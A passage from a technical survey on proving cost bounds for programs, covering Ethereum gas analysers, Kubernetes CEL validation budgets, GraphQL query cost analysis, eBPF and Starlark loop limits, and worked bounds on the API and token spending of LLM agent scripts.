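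The function that ends each game is more of a problem because it runs with a fixed limit of 400,000 gas. An outside service calls it to deliver the random number that the lottery requested. For *p* players, GASTAP's bound on the gas used by the function's instructions is 229,380 + 10,893*p*, plus smaller terms for the lengths of two other inputs. Without those smaller terms, the bound is 392,775 gas for 15 players and 403,668 for 16, which is over the limit.

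Albert and colleagues conclude that the lottery risks getting stuck with 16 or more players, and recommend allowing at most 15. The bound is an upper limit, so a game with 16 players might use less gas and still finish. The bound also does not quite prove that 15 players are safe, because the remaining 7,225 gas would have to cover the smaller terms and the function's use of memory. GASTAP proved that the gas used for memory is finite but found no formula for it.

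GASTAP found no bound for the function that buys tickets. The function counts tickets with a loop that subtracts the minimum bet from the payment until less than one bet remains. If the minimum were zero, the loop would never end. The contract sets the minimum once, in code that runs only when the contract is first put on the blockchain, so GASTAP did not have its value. When the researchers supplied a positive minimum, GASTAP found a bound. A tool that checks an agent's script could have the same problem with a value from a settings file.

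The formulas also use 2018 prices, so someone has to run the analysis again after every repricing, as for the Tezos contracts.

### How many contracts the tools can bound

The 2018 tests covered 258,541 functions from 29,061 contracts. For the cost of instructions, the results were:

| Result | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| Constant bound | 86.37% |
| Bound that depends on the size of inputs or data | 5.48% |
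| No answer within one minute | 5.08% |
| Finite cost, but no formula | 2.74% |
| No limit found for some loop | 0.28% |
| Control flow too complex | 0.05% |

GASTAP thus bounded almost 92% of the functions, a much larger share than analysers achieve on the general-purpose test programs in earlier sections. Contract programmers have an unusual incentive to write code that is easy to bound, since they pay for every instruction and Ethereum's safety guidelines discourage costs that grow with stored data. The figure also excludes 2,059 of the 10,796 files the team collected, because GASTAP could not translate their bytecode. The 2021 version builds the graph with a new method, and Albert and colleagues report that it bounded 90.24% of 318,093 functions.

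Asparagus, a tool from 2023, instead starts with a formula that has unknown coefficients and looks for values that make it a valid bound. For the loop in `findWinner`, suppose the search has reached position *i* in a list of *n* entries and the gas still needed is at most *a* + *bn* − *ci*. Each pass uses 779 gas and raises *i* by one, which lowers the formula by *c*, so *c* must be at least 779. The formula must also never be negative while *i* is at most *n*.

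That last condition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, so a solver can't check them one by one. It can instead use Farkas' lemma, which implies that if one linear inequality follows from others, we can always derive it by multiplying the others by non-negative numbers and adding them up, perhaps with a non-negative constant. Here we know that *n* − *i* ≥ 0, and multiplying by 779 gives 779*n* − 779*i* ≥ 0. So *b* and *c* can both be 779, and *a* can be 0. Since *i* is 0 at the start of the loop, the bound is 779*n*, the same as GASTAP's.

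Asparagus finds polynomial bounds in a similar way, using related theorems by Handelman and Putinar. Under the theorems' conditions, the method is complete, meaning that it will find a bound of the chosen form if one exists, a guarantee that GASTAP lacks.

In tests on 24,188 contracts, Asparagus found gas bounds for 126,269 of 156,735 functions (80.56%), while GASTAP found them for 58.62%. Where both tools found a bound, Asparagus's was tighter in 97.85% of cases. GASTAP bounded a much larger share of functions in its developers' own tests. Those tests used different contracts and, in 2018, excluded the ones GASTAP could not translate, so a tool's success rate clearly depends a great deal on which programs are counted.

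### Storage prices that depend on earlier instructions

A contract's largest costs often come from its storage, where prices depend on what the transaction has already done. Albert, Correas and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Storage Cost Bounds via Unsound Resource Analysis*, list these prices:

| Operation on one storage location | Gas |
|---|---|
| First access in a transaction (for a write, this is added to a charge below) | 2,100 |
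| Later read | 100 |
| Write that replaces a zero, if the location also held zero when the transaction began | 20,000 |
| First change to a location that held another number | 2,900 |
| Any other write | 100 |

GASTAP and Asparagus originally used the maximum gas for every access, which is 2,100 for a read and 22,100 for a write. This is sound but often very loose. If a loop reads the same location 100 times, the bound is 210,000 gas, but the loop's reads use only 12,000, because the first takes 2,100 and the other 99 take 100 each.

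The 2024 method first runs the usual analyser with charges that are deliberately too low, 100 gas for every read and 2,900 for every write. This gives an unsound result, so the method then adds enough gas to make it sound. In the example, the 100 reads come to 10,000 gas. Only one of them can be the first access, so the correction is 2,000 gas and the bound is exactly 12,000.

The correction is harder to work out when a loop has branches. Suppose a loop makes ten passes and may write any value to the same storage location on each pass. The sequence that uses the most gas alternates between zero and a nonzero value. Five writes then use 20,000 gas each, the other five use 100 each, and the first access adds 2,100. The total is 102,600 gas, less than half of the 221,000 that the old method would give.

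The analysis uses a Max-SMT solver to find the worst sequence. The solver looks for the highest-scoring solution that obeys a set of logical rules. Here the rules describe the paths that the contract can take, and the score is the gas that the low prices left out. If the analysis can't tell which location an instruction uses, it keeps the highest price for that instruction.

Albert and colleagues added the method to both GASTAP and Asparagus and tested it on more than 400,000 functions. The storage bounds fell by 13–17% on average. The paper gives the largest reduction as 75% in one place and 80% in another. The average reduction is much smaller than in the examples above because those examples repeatedly use a single location. A contract that writes each new value to a different location incurs the higher gas charge every time, so its original bound contains little overestimation to remove.

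### Contracts that become too expensive to use

A contract whose gas use grows with its stored data can become permanently unusable. Suppose an auction contract has one function that refunds every losing bid, and each refund uses 30,000 gas. Under the cap of 16,777,216 gas, a transaction can refund at most 558 bids after the flat charge. If there are 559, the transaction runs out of gas on the last one and the network reverses all the other refunds. Trying again gives the same result, so the bidders' money stays locked in the contract.

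Before Fusaka, the same function could have returned 1,999 bids, because one transaction could use a whole block's gas. A contract that was safe when written may therefore have become unsafe when the protocol changed. Wahrstätter advises users to divide large jobs into smaller transactions, but they can do this only if the contract has a function that handles part of the list.

An attacker can cause the failure deliberately by placing hundreds of tiny bids. *MadMax* presents a tool that searches for contracts with this weakness. The attacker can't take the money, but might still want to harm a competitor or demand a ransom. However, the attacker pays gas for every bid, and Albert and colleagues note that the attack may not be worth the cost.

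The tool looks for patterns in a contract's bytecode and does not calculate a bound. For example, it checks whether a loop goes through data that anyone can add to, and whether the loop could safely resume where it stopped. This made it fast enough to analyse every contract on Ethereum in 10 hours. The contracts it flagged held more than $2.8 billion in total. When the researchers inspected a sample by hand, 81% of the warnings were correct.

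That 81% is the share of warnings that were correct, and it doesn't measure how many vulnerable contracts the search missed. A formula from GASTAP is stronger evidence because it shows how large the data can safely grow. A programmer can then stop accepting bids at that size. It is better to have each bidder withdraw their own money in a separate transaction, so the gas needed doesn't depend on the number of bidders.

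Without its limit of 200 complaints, the refund script would also cost more as the queue grew, but the refunds it had already made would stand. On Ethereum, the rule that protects users from half-finished transactions also prevents the auction from making any progress.

### Whether an exact cost could replace the meter

A contract with a proved upper bound on its gas still needs a meter. Das and Qadeer explain in *Exact and Linear-Time Gas-Cost Analysis* that if a user pays for the upper bound and the contract uses less, the meter is needed to calculate the refund. They add that metering takes about 20% of execution time on Libra, a blockchain project that Facebook started. If an analyser could prove the exact cost in advance, the network could charge that amount and run the contract without metering.

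Most programs have no single exact gas cost because their branches use different amounts. Das and Qadeer's tool, GasBoX, solves this by making the branches equal. Suppose an auction function uses 50 gas to record a new bid and 30 to reject a second bid from the same person. GasBoX adds an instruction to the rejecting branch that returns 20 gas to the user. Both branches then account for exactly 50 gas, and the program handles a repayment only once per branch instead of updating a meter at every instruction.

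Loops need another method, similar to the credits in AARA. When someone places a bid, the contract stores enough gas with the bid to pay for returning it later. The function that returns all the bids then costs its caller nothing, however many bids there are. Unlike AARA's credits, this is real gas that the user pays for and the contract holds, and the language prevents programs from copying it.

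This design would also keep the auction from getting stuck, because every bid would include the gas needed to return it. But it can change what a contract does. In Das and Qadeer's bank contract, each account stores 65 gas for its next interest payment. Once an account has used up this gas, the bank pays it no interest until its owner adds more.

Under the soundness theorem, every finished call uses exactly the gas that GasBoX has verified. Das and Qadeer tested the tool on 13 contracts with 1,729 lines in total, including a version of the EthereumPot lottery. The whole analysis took about 5 milliseconds, so a computer on the network could run the check before accepting a transaction. However, they rewrote the contracts in a small language of their own and counted every basic operation as 1 unit of gas.

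Ethereum's actual gas costs would make the method much harder to apply. GasBoX accepts only constant costs, but a storage read on Ethereum costs 100 gas if the transaction has already used that location and 2,100 if it hasn't. The program could pay 2,100 every time and return 2,000 when the lower cost applies, but it would then have to keep track of which locations the transaction had used, as the meter does now.

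Calls between contracts are another obstacle. A contract can call another whose address it receives as an input, and because the called code could be anything, no constant can bound the gas it uses. Ethereum would have to ban such calls or keep metering them as they run. Stored gas is also a problem when the gas charged for operations changes. If an upgrade doubled the gas needed to return a bid, each existing bid would hold only half of what it needed, and the proof would no longer apply.

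## Cost limits checked when code is submitted

Ethereum accepts contracts with almost any kind of loop and relies on a meter to stop those that use too many resources. Other platforms restrict the language so that programmers can't write open-ended loops. A server can then estimate a program's worst case in milliseconds when someone submits it, and reject the program if it exceeds the limit.

### Validation rules in Kubernetes

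Kubernetes runs software on groups of machines. Its API server keeps a record of everything that should be running, and users can define new kinds of record with their own validation rules. For example, a rule might require that the minimum number of copies of a program not exceed the maximum. The API server evaluates these rules itself, so one slow rule could delay everyone who shares the server.

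Users write the rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL). A CEL program is a single expression that can repeat work only by going through a list or map, so every rule finishes. CEL has no `while` loops, recursion or network requests. Kubernetes' *KEP-2876* (2021), the proposal to use CEL for these rules, notes that a check that has to contact another system still needs a webhook, a separate service that the API server calls. CEL also can't handle data with no fixed limit on nesting, such as folders within folders.

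CEL measures work in cost units, which depend only on the expression and its data, not on the machine. Kubernetes assigns 1 unit to a comparison and at least 40 to writing out a list. Matching text against a regular expression (a pattern such as "letters only") takes roughly as many units as the length of the pattern multiplied by the length of the text. Some of these values are guesses. According to a comment in the source code from Kubernetes (2022), the number of units for a pattern search should depend on how many parts the pattern has, but only the pattern's length is available to the code, so it assumes at least four characters per part.

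When someone submits a rule, the server estimates how many units it could use in the worst case and rejects the rule if the estimate is too high. When the rule runs, the server counts the units it actually uses. The Kubernetes settings file *config.go* allows 1,000,000 units for one expression, or about a tenth of a second, and 10,000,000 for all the rules that check an object. If a rule exceeds its limit, the interpreter stops and returns an error.

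A rule that passes the first check can still fail the second. The limit on estimates is high, so usually only quadratic or worse work on data with no size limit exceeds it (Kubernetes, 2022). *Kubernetes CRD Validation Using CEL* (Google Open Source Blog, 2023) gives the example of a large object made up of one long list.

### Declaring a maximum size

To estimate a rule's cost, the server needs a maximum length for every list and string that the rule reads. Kubernetes illustrates this with a rule that every string in a list called `foo` must contain the words "a string". Leaving out some of the syntax, the definition is:

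```
foo:
  type: array
  maxItems: 25
  items:
    type: string
    maxLength: 10
  rule: self.all(x, x.contains('a string'))
```

The server accepts the rule with the lines for `maxItems` and `maxLength` but rejects it without them, because its estimated cost is then more than 100 times the budget.

The difference comes from the sizes the server assumes. Requests can be up to 3 MB. According to Kubernetes' *limits.go* (2022), the shortest string takes two bytes, for its quotation marks. With a comma after each one, a request can hold about a million strings. A single string can also have about three million characters. Multiplying these figures gives three trillion characters to search, whereas the declared limits allow only 25 × 10 = 250.

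The estimate of three trillion is about a million times too high. As with the message buffer earlier, it multiplies two maximums that can't occur together, since no request can contain a million strings of three million characters each. Estimates for nested lists have the same flaw. The server accepts a rule that every number in a list must equal 5, even if the list has no size limit, but rejects the same rule for a list of lists. A 3 MB request can't hold more numbers in nested lists than in a flat one, so the second rule never makes more comparisons than the first.

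Unlike the loop limits that programmers supply to timing tools, a declared size can't turn out to be too low, because the API server rejects any object with a 26th string. This makes the definition less flexible, since users who need 26 strings must wait for a new one.

The designers wanted most rules to work without declared sizes. In *KEP-2876*'s experiments, going through a list of about 1.57 million very small elements took 400 milliseconds, which the designers multiplied by five as a safety margin. They therefore allow rules that do a moderate amount of work per element. But a rule that compares every element with every other would need 900 million comparisons for a list of 30,000 elements, compared with only 10,000 for a list with a declared maximum of 100.

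The estimates still cause problems in practice. A bug report from Red Hat describes an installation that failed because rules were more than 100 times over budget. In another case, the estimator did not use the maximum length that programmers had declared for fields that hold either a number or a string, so Red Hat had to fix the estimator itself. Speed's (2024) conference talk, *Exceeded Your Validation Cost Budget*, covers how quite simple rules get rejected. Correcting the estimator is also risky, because raising or lowering its estimates changes which rules the server accepts. According to the source code, any such change is a breaking one.

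### A permission check that cost one unit

CEL can count the steps its interpreter runs, but not work done outside the interpreter. Admission policies, which use CEL to accept or refuse requests to the API server, can trigger such work. For example, a policy can check whether a user has permission to do something, and a separate part of the server works out the answer.

Kubernetes' *KEP-3488*, the proposal for these policies, deals with this by counting each permission check as 350,000 units, which limits an expression to two checks and a whole policy to 28. The meter is the only protection, because the server often has no information about the structure of the data a policy will receive and so can't enforce an estimate in advance.

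In *ValidatingAdmissionPolicy*, Kubernetes developer cici37 (2024) reported that the server was not applying this cost to admission policies. The component that held the costs of Kubernetes' own functions wasn't connected, so each check counted as the default 1 unit. In the report's example, one expression makes ten checks. These should have counted as 3,500,000 units, well over the limit, but the expression ran without an error. Another developer found that a policy could make "practically unlimited" checks.

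The tests had missed the mistake because one of them connected the missing component itself, and another didn't include any of the affected functions. By then the feature was in general use, and using the correct cost could break policies that people relied on. The developers had no easy way to find those policies, since a policy's cost depends on the objects it checks. They considered applying the correct cost only to new policies, but chose a temporary setting instead, which Kubernetes' *Adding a deprecating featurer gate to fix cost* introduced. Kubernetes has since removed the setting and always uses the correct cost.

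Ethereum similarly mispriced the instruction that attackers exploited in 2016. A default of 1 is particularly dangerous for an outside call. The Tezos tool described earlier assigns an infinite cost to any function whose cost is unknown, so a missing price causes it to reject the program rather than let it run without a limit.

### Multiplying page sizes in GraphQL

GraphQL is a query language for web services. A client sends a query that describes the data it wants, including data nested inside other data, and the server returns all of it in one response. A query has no loops, but a short one can still ask for an enormous amount of data. Cha, Wittern and colleagues, in *A Principled Approach to GraphQL Query Cost Analysis*, give an example for the code-hosting service GitHub. Shortened, it looks like this:

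```
organization "nodejs"
  repository "node"
    first 100 issues
      repository of each issue
        first 100 issues
          repository of each issue
```

We bound the size of the response by multiplying the page sizes down to each level of nesting and adding the results. The query can return up to 1 organization, 1 repository, 100 issues, 100 repositories, 10,000 issues and 10,000 repositories, or 20,202 objects in total. Most of these are duplicates, because every issue belongs to the same repository. Adding one more level of issues and repositories raises the total above two million.

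Cha and colleagues also bound the number of times the server calls a resolver, a function that fetches one field. Fetching a list of 100 issues takes one call but returns 100 objects, so the two bounds need slightly different rules. For a list of at most *l* items, where *w* is the weight of the call or object and *c* is the cost of everything nested inside one item, the rules are

calls: *w* + *l* × *c*

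objects: *l* × (*w* + *c*)

In the example, the server makes 3 calls to reach the first list of issues, 2 for each of those 100 issues, and 1 for each of the 10,000 issues below them. The total is 3 + 200 + 10,000 = 10,203.

Cha and colleagues prove that their bounds are sound, provided that the server never returns more items than the query asks for and that there is a default maximum for any list whose length the query doesn't specify. Yelp, a business review site, broke the first condition because two of its resolvers ignored the requested page size, which Yelp confirmed was a bug.

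### Results on GitHub and Yelp

To test the analysis, Cha and colleagues randomly generated queries and collected 10,000 responses, half from GitHub and half from Yelp. None of the bounds was too low. Configuring the analysis took 50 lines for GitHub, whose description of its data is 22,071 lines long, and 39 lines for Yelp.

| How close the bound was | GitHub, calls | GitHub, objects | Yelp, calls | Yelp, objects |
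|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 54.7% | 8.4% | 60.1% | 21.8% |
| Less than 25% too high | 84.9% | 60.3% | 63.0% | 26.1% |
| Less than 50% too high | 92.2% | 84.0% | 66.7% | 30.1% |

The median analysis took 3 milliseconds on a laptop. The bounds were loosest for large queries, because the services often had less data than the queries requested. The test queries may not resemble those people write, and the researchers left out very resource-intensive ones to avoid overloading the services.

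They also tested three open-source tools on the GitHub queries. One overestimated by a median of 634%, compared with 19% for the new analysis, because it couldn't read page sizes from the query. The other two underestimated about 64% of queries because they counted any list without pages as a single object. If a query nests three such lists with 20 items each, these tools count 1 object at the innermost level instead of 8,000.

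GitHub's own estimate had the same flaw. Cha and colleagues sent GitHub a query whose result would grow exponentially with the query's depth. GitHub's analysis underestimated the cost and accepted the query, and the server worked on it until the query reached a time limit. That limit kept the risk small, and GitHub corrected its analysis after they reported the problem.

Many services had no such protection. Of 30 public GraphQL services that the researchers checked in 2020, 25 described no method of analysing queries.

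### When sound bounds reject too many queries

*Learning GraphQL Query Costs* (Mavroudeas, Baudart and colleagues, 2021) argues that sound bounds are often too loose to use as a filter. One of its example queries asks GitHub for some licences, two issues and up to 100 programming languages used in a repository. The bound is 118 objects, but the repository uses only 5 languages, so the response contains 23. A service with a limit of 100 objects would reject this query even though the response is well under the limit.

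Their alternative is a forecast from machine learning. It uses the number of times each field appears in a query, the query's structure, and a few summary figures, including the bound from Cha and colleagues. They trained and tested it on more than 100,000 responses from GitHub and 30,000 from Yelp:

| Service | Average response, in objects | Average error of the bound | Average error of the forecast |
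|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 80 | 29.2 | 8.8 |
| Yelp | 1,299 | 14,411.1 | 57.2 |

In simulations, a filter that used the forecast accepted more queries than one that used the bound, but it also let through some that went over budget. For GitHub, up to 8% of queries went over, by up to 20%. For Yelp, with a low budget, slightly more than 20% of queries went over, by up to 200%.

These errors matter little if a service gives each client a daily quota, because overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. In the simulations, the average total stayed within the total budget. The errors matter much more if a single query can overload the server. The researchers simulated malicious queries by raising the bound and leaving the rest of the query's description unchanged. The forecast rose too, but for Yelp it eventually levelled off because the model could not extrapolate beyond its training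 data. A service can use the forecast for quotas and the sound bound, with a generous limit, to block the most extreme queries.

Another solution is to accept only queries that the service's programmers have approved in advance. GraphQL.js' *Operation Complexity Controls*, part of the documentation for a widely used GraphQL library, recommends this for live services and suggests running the cost analysis during development. Clients then lose the freedom to write their own queries, which is one of the main reasons to use GraphQL.

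### Loops in eBPF and Starlark

CEL and GraphQL suit short expressions and queries, but some platforms need to accept whole programs. The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel originally rejected every loop, but since Linux 5.3 (2019) it has accepted loops that it can simulate to the end. It simulates the program one instruction at a time and tracks the range of values each register can hold. If it reaches an instruction in a state that an earlier check already covers, it stops following that path.

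The verifier counts the instructions in every simulated pass through a loop towards its limit of one million. A ten-instruction loop that makes 1,000 passes counts as about 10,000 instructions. With 200,000 passes, the verifier rejects the loop, although a processor could run it in a few milliseconds. Programmers often have to add checks to correct code or rearrange it until the verifier can analyse it. They also have only 512 bytes of stack space for local variables and can call only the kernel functions that eBPF makes available.

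For longer loops, eBPF has a function, `bpf_loop`, that repeats a piece of code up to 2²³ times, or about 8.4 million. The verifier checks the repeated code without simulating every pass. One such loop can contain another, which allows about 7 × 10¹³ passes, or almost 20 hours of running time at a billion passes per second. The limit of one million therefore applies only to the instructions the verifier inspects and does not bound how many the program runs.

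Starlark is a simplified form of Python that Google developed for configuring its build tool, Bazel. Its specification has no `while` loops and bans recursion. A `for` loop must go through a finite sequence, and the program can't change a list while looping over it. The refund script would be easy to write in Starlark because its loop and retries have fixed limits. The script that waits as long as necessary for a remote job can't be written in Starlark unless the platform supplies a function that does the waiting. Without one, the programmer has to choose a maximum number of status checks.

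These rules guarantee that a program's loops end, but the loops can still run for a very long time. Two nested loops of a billion passes each are valid Starlark and would take about 32 years at a billion passes per second. Programmers who want a `while` loop often write a `for` loop over a very large range and exit early, which gives an analyser a loop bound far above the real number of passes. The Go version of Starlark therefore lets the platform set a maximum number of steps, which a meter enforces as the program runs.

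## Bounding the API calls and money of an agent script

The refund script has fixed limits on its passes and retries, so we can price it with simple arithmetic. For each of up to 200 complaints, it calls `lookup`, then `ask_model` and, if the model's output calls for a refund, `pay`. It tries each call up to three times.

### Pricing the refund script

Three rules are enough to bound the cost of a script like this. A sequence of steps costs the sum of its steps. A branch costs at most as much as its more expensive side. A loop costs at most its maximum number of passes times the cost of its most expensive pass. Three attempts at a call count as a loop of three passes.

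Suppose the model's provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A model call uses at most 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, so it costs at most $0.009 + $0.0075 = $0.0165. A lookup costs $0.01, so one attempt at each costs at most $0.0265. We also assume the payment service charges no fee.

| Line | Most attempts | Most per attempt | Most in total |
|---|---|---|---|
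| `lookup` | 200 × 3 = 600 | $0.01 | $6.00 |
| `ask_model` | 200 × 3 = 600 | $0.0165 | $9.90 |
| `pay`, if a retry cannot pay twice | 600, of which 200 pay | $50 | $10,000 |
| `pay`, if a retry can pay twice | 600 | $50 | $30,000 |

The fees are therefore at most 200 × 3 × $0.0265 = $15.90. The refunds are at most $10,000 if the payment service recognises a repeated request, and $30,000 if it doesn't. The larger figure covers a run in which the service pays every customer three times because the script never receives the first two confirmations.

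The bound on fees is tight. A run reaches it if every lookup and model call fails twice and then succeeds, and the providers charge for the failures. If failed attempts were free, the fees would be at most 200 × $0.0265 = $5.30. But even a provider that doesn't charge for failures may charge for a reply that arrives just after the script stops waiting, and then charge again for the retry.

With *N* complaints, *A* attempts per call, a lookup price of *l*, token prices *p*ᵢ and *p*ₒ, and limits of *I* input and *O* output tokens, the general formula is

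fees ≤ *N* · *A* · (*l* + *p*ᵢ*I* + *p*ₒ*O*)

A shop that changes providers only has to put in the new prices. The figures come from three places, and each can be wrong in its own way:

| Where the figure comes from | Figures | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The code | 200 complaints, 3 attempts | A client library also retries on its own |
| Declared limits | 3,000 and 500 tokens, $50 per refund | Nothing enforces the limit |
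| Price lists and terms of service | $0.01, $3 and $15, charges for failures, handling of repeated payments | The provider changes them |

The client library may make retries that don't appear in the script. If it sends each request up to three times before it reports a failure, the script's three attempts can become nine requests, which raises the bound on fees to $47.70 and the bound on repeated refunds to $90,000.

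Refunds make up 99.8% of the smaller total, so cheaper tokens would hardly change the shop's risk. Sending an identifier with each payment would help much more, if the service uses identifiers to recognise repeats. The script should also reject any amount over $50. If it stopped issuing refunds after 50 complaints as well, refunds could total at most $2,500.

### The most that one model call can cost

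The $0.0165 limit holds only if the input stays within 3,000 tokens. The script builds the input from the complaint and the order history, and neither has a fixed length. A customer who pasted 200,000 tokens into a complaint would raise the input cost of each attempt from $0.009 to $0.60. The script should count the tokens and shorten or reject any input longer than 3,000 tokens.

OpenAI's *Counting tokens* describes a service that returns the exact number of input tokens before the script sends a request. Counting only the text can give too low a figure, because message structure, tool descriptions and files can add tokens, as OpenAI warns. Providers may add text too. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that when thinking is on, requests automatically include an extra system prompt.

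Output is harder to limit because many models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers bill it as output. A two-word answer can come with thousands of reasoning tokens. The bound is safe only if the output cap covers these tokens too:

| Provider | Does the output cap cover reasoning? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes. `max_tokens` is a hard cap on thinking and answer together |
| OpenAI | Yes. `max_output_tokens` covers reasoning, the visible answer and hidden formatting tokens |
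| Google | Apparently. Its advice treats thinking and the answer as sharing one limit |

The evidence for Google's Gemini models is indirect. Google advises developers that a lower thinking level leaves more of the total output limit for the answer. In the forum thread *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, a developer describes a Gemini 2.5 Pro call that used 65,535 thinking tokens and stopped at the limit without giving an answer. At our prices, that call would cost about $1.04, including its 17,759 input tokens.

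Other settings influence reasoning without capping it. Anthropic calls its `effort` setting soft guidance, and Google warns that a Gemini model may exceed its thinking budget. Callers can't always turn reasoning off either. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 reject requests to disable it, while Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts them unless the effort setting is very high.

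A cap of 500 tokens may therefore be too low for the refund script. The model might use all 500 tokens on reasoning and return nothing. If the script treats this as a failure, it might make three paid attempts and still have no decision. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when developers start using its reasoning models. With a cap of 25,000, one model call could cost $0.384, and the script's fees could reach $236.40, about 15 times the original bound.

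Other options can change the price of a call. In OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, the `n` setting requests several answers at once, so the bound must multiply the output cap by `n`. OpenAI also offers a "pro" mode that does more work behind each answer and bills all of it. If some input tokens cost more, such as those the provider stores in a cache, a simple bound should use the highest price for every input token.

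The provider enforces the output cap on its own servers, so an analyser has to assume that the cap holds and that the price list is correct. If the provider's counter were faulty, a script could cost more than its proved bound.

### Loops in which a model chooses the next step

The model in the refund script only answers a question, but in many agent scripts it also decides what to do next. In the common ReAct loop, the model reasons about the task and chooses a tool, the script runs the tool, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Anthropic notes that `max_tokens` applies separately to each request in such a loop, so it does not limit the total.

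*$\lambda_A$* (Liu, 2026) presents a small formal language for describing these agents. Developers often configure an agent in a settings file that lists its model, its tools and its maximum number of steps. Liu's program translates this file into λ_A, where a loop with body *e* and a limit of *n* steps is written fix*ₙ* *e*. The body receives the current text and a function, here called `self`, that runs the loop again with a limit of *n* − 1. When the limit reaches 0, the loop returns its input unchanged.

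Liu's cost theorem states that

cost ≤ *n* × the cost of the most expensive call

In the proof, Liu assumes that each pass of the loop makes at most one paid call. The loop makes at most *n* passes, so the agent makes at most *n* paid calls. An agent with a limit of 20 steps and a model that costs $0.01 per call would therefore cost at most $0.20. The bound holds whatever the model outputs, because the loop itself enforces the step limit.

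However, a normal step makes two calls, one to the model and one to the tool the model selects. Liu's description of a step includes both, and Liu's tests of the theorem allow 40 calls for a 20-step research agent, which made 15. A sound bound has to add the two costs. If each step makes a model call for $0.0165 and a lookup for $0.01, 20 steps can cost 20 × $0.0265 = $0.53, but the theorem's bound is only 20 × $0.0165 = $0.33.

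The theorem also assumes that each pass continues the loop at most once, and the language does not enforce this. Consider this body:

```
body(self, x) = self(self(ask_model(x)))
```

With a limit of 1, the loop makes one model call. With a limit of 2, it makes one call and then runs the one-step loop twice, for a total of three calls. Each increase of one in the limit doubles the number of calls and adds one, so a limit of *n* allows 2ⁿ − 1 calls. A limit of 20 allows 1,048,575 calls, which would cost $10,485.75 at one cent each, while the theorem gives $0.20.

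λ_A accepts this body because its types check only that `self` takes text and returns text. An ordinary ReAct loop continues at most once per pass, so it avoids the problem. To rule it out in general, the language could give `self` an affine type, which would let each pass use it only once. Alternatively, a single counter could limit the steps of the whole run. Liu checked many results about λ_A in the proof assistant Coq, but the cost theorem is not on the list.

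### How a growing context raises the cost

The theorem needs the cost of the most expensive call, which is easy to underestimate. Many agents send the whole history of the task with every model call, so each call has more input than the last. Suppose the first call has 2,000 input tokens and each step adds 1,500. The twentieth call then has 2,000 + 19 × 1,500 = 30,500. There are three ways someone might estimate the total for 20 steps:

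| Method | Input tokens | Cost at $3 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the growth: 20 × 2,000 | 40,000 | $0.12 |
| Add up the 20 calls | 325,000 | $0.98 |
| Multiply the steps by the largest call: 20 × 30,500 | 610,000 | $1.83 |

The 40,000 figure is not an upper bound, since the run can use eight times as much. The 610,000 figure is sound but nearly twice the true worst case because, like COSTA's bound for the job-checking script, it counts every pass as if it used as much as the largest one.

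For *n* steps that start at *a* tokens and add *g* each time, the exact total is

*an* + *g* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The second term is quadratic, so doubling the limit to 40 steps raises the total almost fourfold, to 1.25 million tokens.

The analyser also needs a limit on *g*. Each step adds the model's output and the tool's result to the history. Limiting the output to 500 tokens and each result to 1,000 would give the 1,500 in the example. Without a limit on results, one large web page could add more tokens than the rest of the run.

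Hidden reasoning can add to the history too. Anthropic charges for earlier thinking as input if it stays in the context, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reuse available reasoning from earlier turns by default. Google's models return encrypted "thought signatures", which count as input when the script sends them back. If the output cap is 25,000 tokens and all of the output stays in the history, *g* can reach 26,000, and the 20 steps can use 4.98 million input tokens, which would cost $14.94.

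Providers often charge less for input that is already in their cache, and most of an agent's history is the same from call to call. A bound can use the lower price only if the analyser can show that the tokens will be in the cache, just as a WCET analyser must for a line of code. A cache hit can depend on small details. In a demonstration by Anthropic, the second of three requests reads 3,546 tokens from the cache, but the third changes the effort setting, so the provider has to process and store the same tokens again.

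### A fixed workflow or an agent at every step

An agent can write a plan once and let ordinary software carry it out, or it can choose every step itself. Parmar (2026), in *Separating Intelligence from Execution*, gives cost formulas for both. If an agent makes *N* tool calls and chooses each one after reading all the earlier results, it uses

*T*(task) + Σᵢ [results of calls 1 to *i* − 1 + reasoning for call *i* + request for call *i*]

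tokens, where the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *N*. The total grows with the square of *N* if the results are of similar size. A fixed workflow that runs *K* times uses

*C*(design) + *K* × *C*(run)

Parmar applied the formulas to a task that copies information about a computer cluster into a database. The workflow has 67 steps, and its loops expand to about 2,000 tool calls. Designing the workflow takes an estimated 54,000 tokens, and starting each run takes about 150. An agent that handles every item itself takes 1,246,800 tokens per run. Over ten runs, the workflow takes 55,500 tokens and the agent takes 12,468,000.

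These figures are estimates, and Parmar's appendix gives 1,315,200 for the agent because it counts more types of resource. The agent's estimate also uses a flat 600 tokens for most steps, which leaves out the growth in the formula. The comparison is a little unfair to agents, since few would handle 2,000 similar items one by one if they could write a script. The saving comes mainly from taking the model out of the loop, which any script can do.

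Suppose an agent handles the 200 complaints in the refund queue by choosing every lookup and payment itself, taking 400 steps in one conversation. If the context starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 1,500 per step, the formula gives 120.5 million input tokens, which cost $361.50. The refund script uses at most 600,000 input tokens, which cost $1.80, if every call succeeds the first time.

The script also gives the shop a tighter bound on refunds. It can pay at most once per complaint, so refunds total at most $10,000 if retries are safe. If an agent chose every step instead, any step could be a payment, and an analyser that knew only the step limit and the $50 maximum would have to allow for 400 × $50 = $20,000.

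Parallel steps need a separate rule, because running them together saves time but not money. When Parmar switched off parallel steps, the same work took 68 seconds instead of 42. An analyser adds the costs of parallel branches to bound spending, but it can use the slowest branch to bound time if the branches actually run at the same time.

### The least that an agent can spend

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) considers the minimum resources an agent could use, rather than the maximum. It studies the harness, the software around a model that manages its context, memory and tools. Its theory keeps the model's abilities fixed and counts model calls, tokens, memory transfers and checks.

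They analyze a chain of *n* steps in which each step needs only the previous result. If each result has *b* tokens, resending the whole history uses input proportional to *n*²*b*, while sending only the latest result uses input proportional to *nb*. In our 20-step example, sending only the 2,000 starting tokens and the latest 1,500-token result would reduce the total input from 325,000 tokens to 2,000 + 19 × 3,500 = 68,500. This works only if no step needs an older result.

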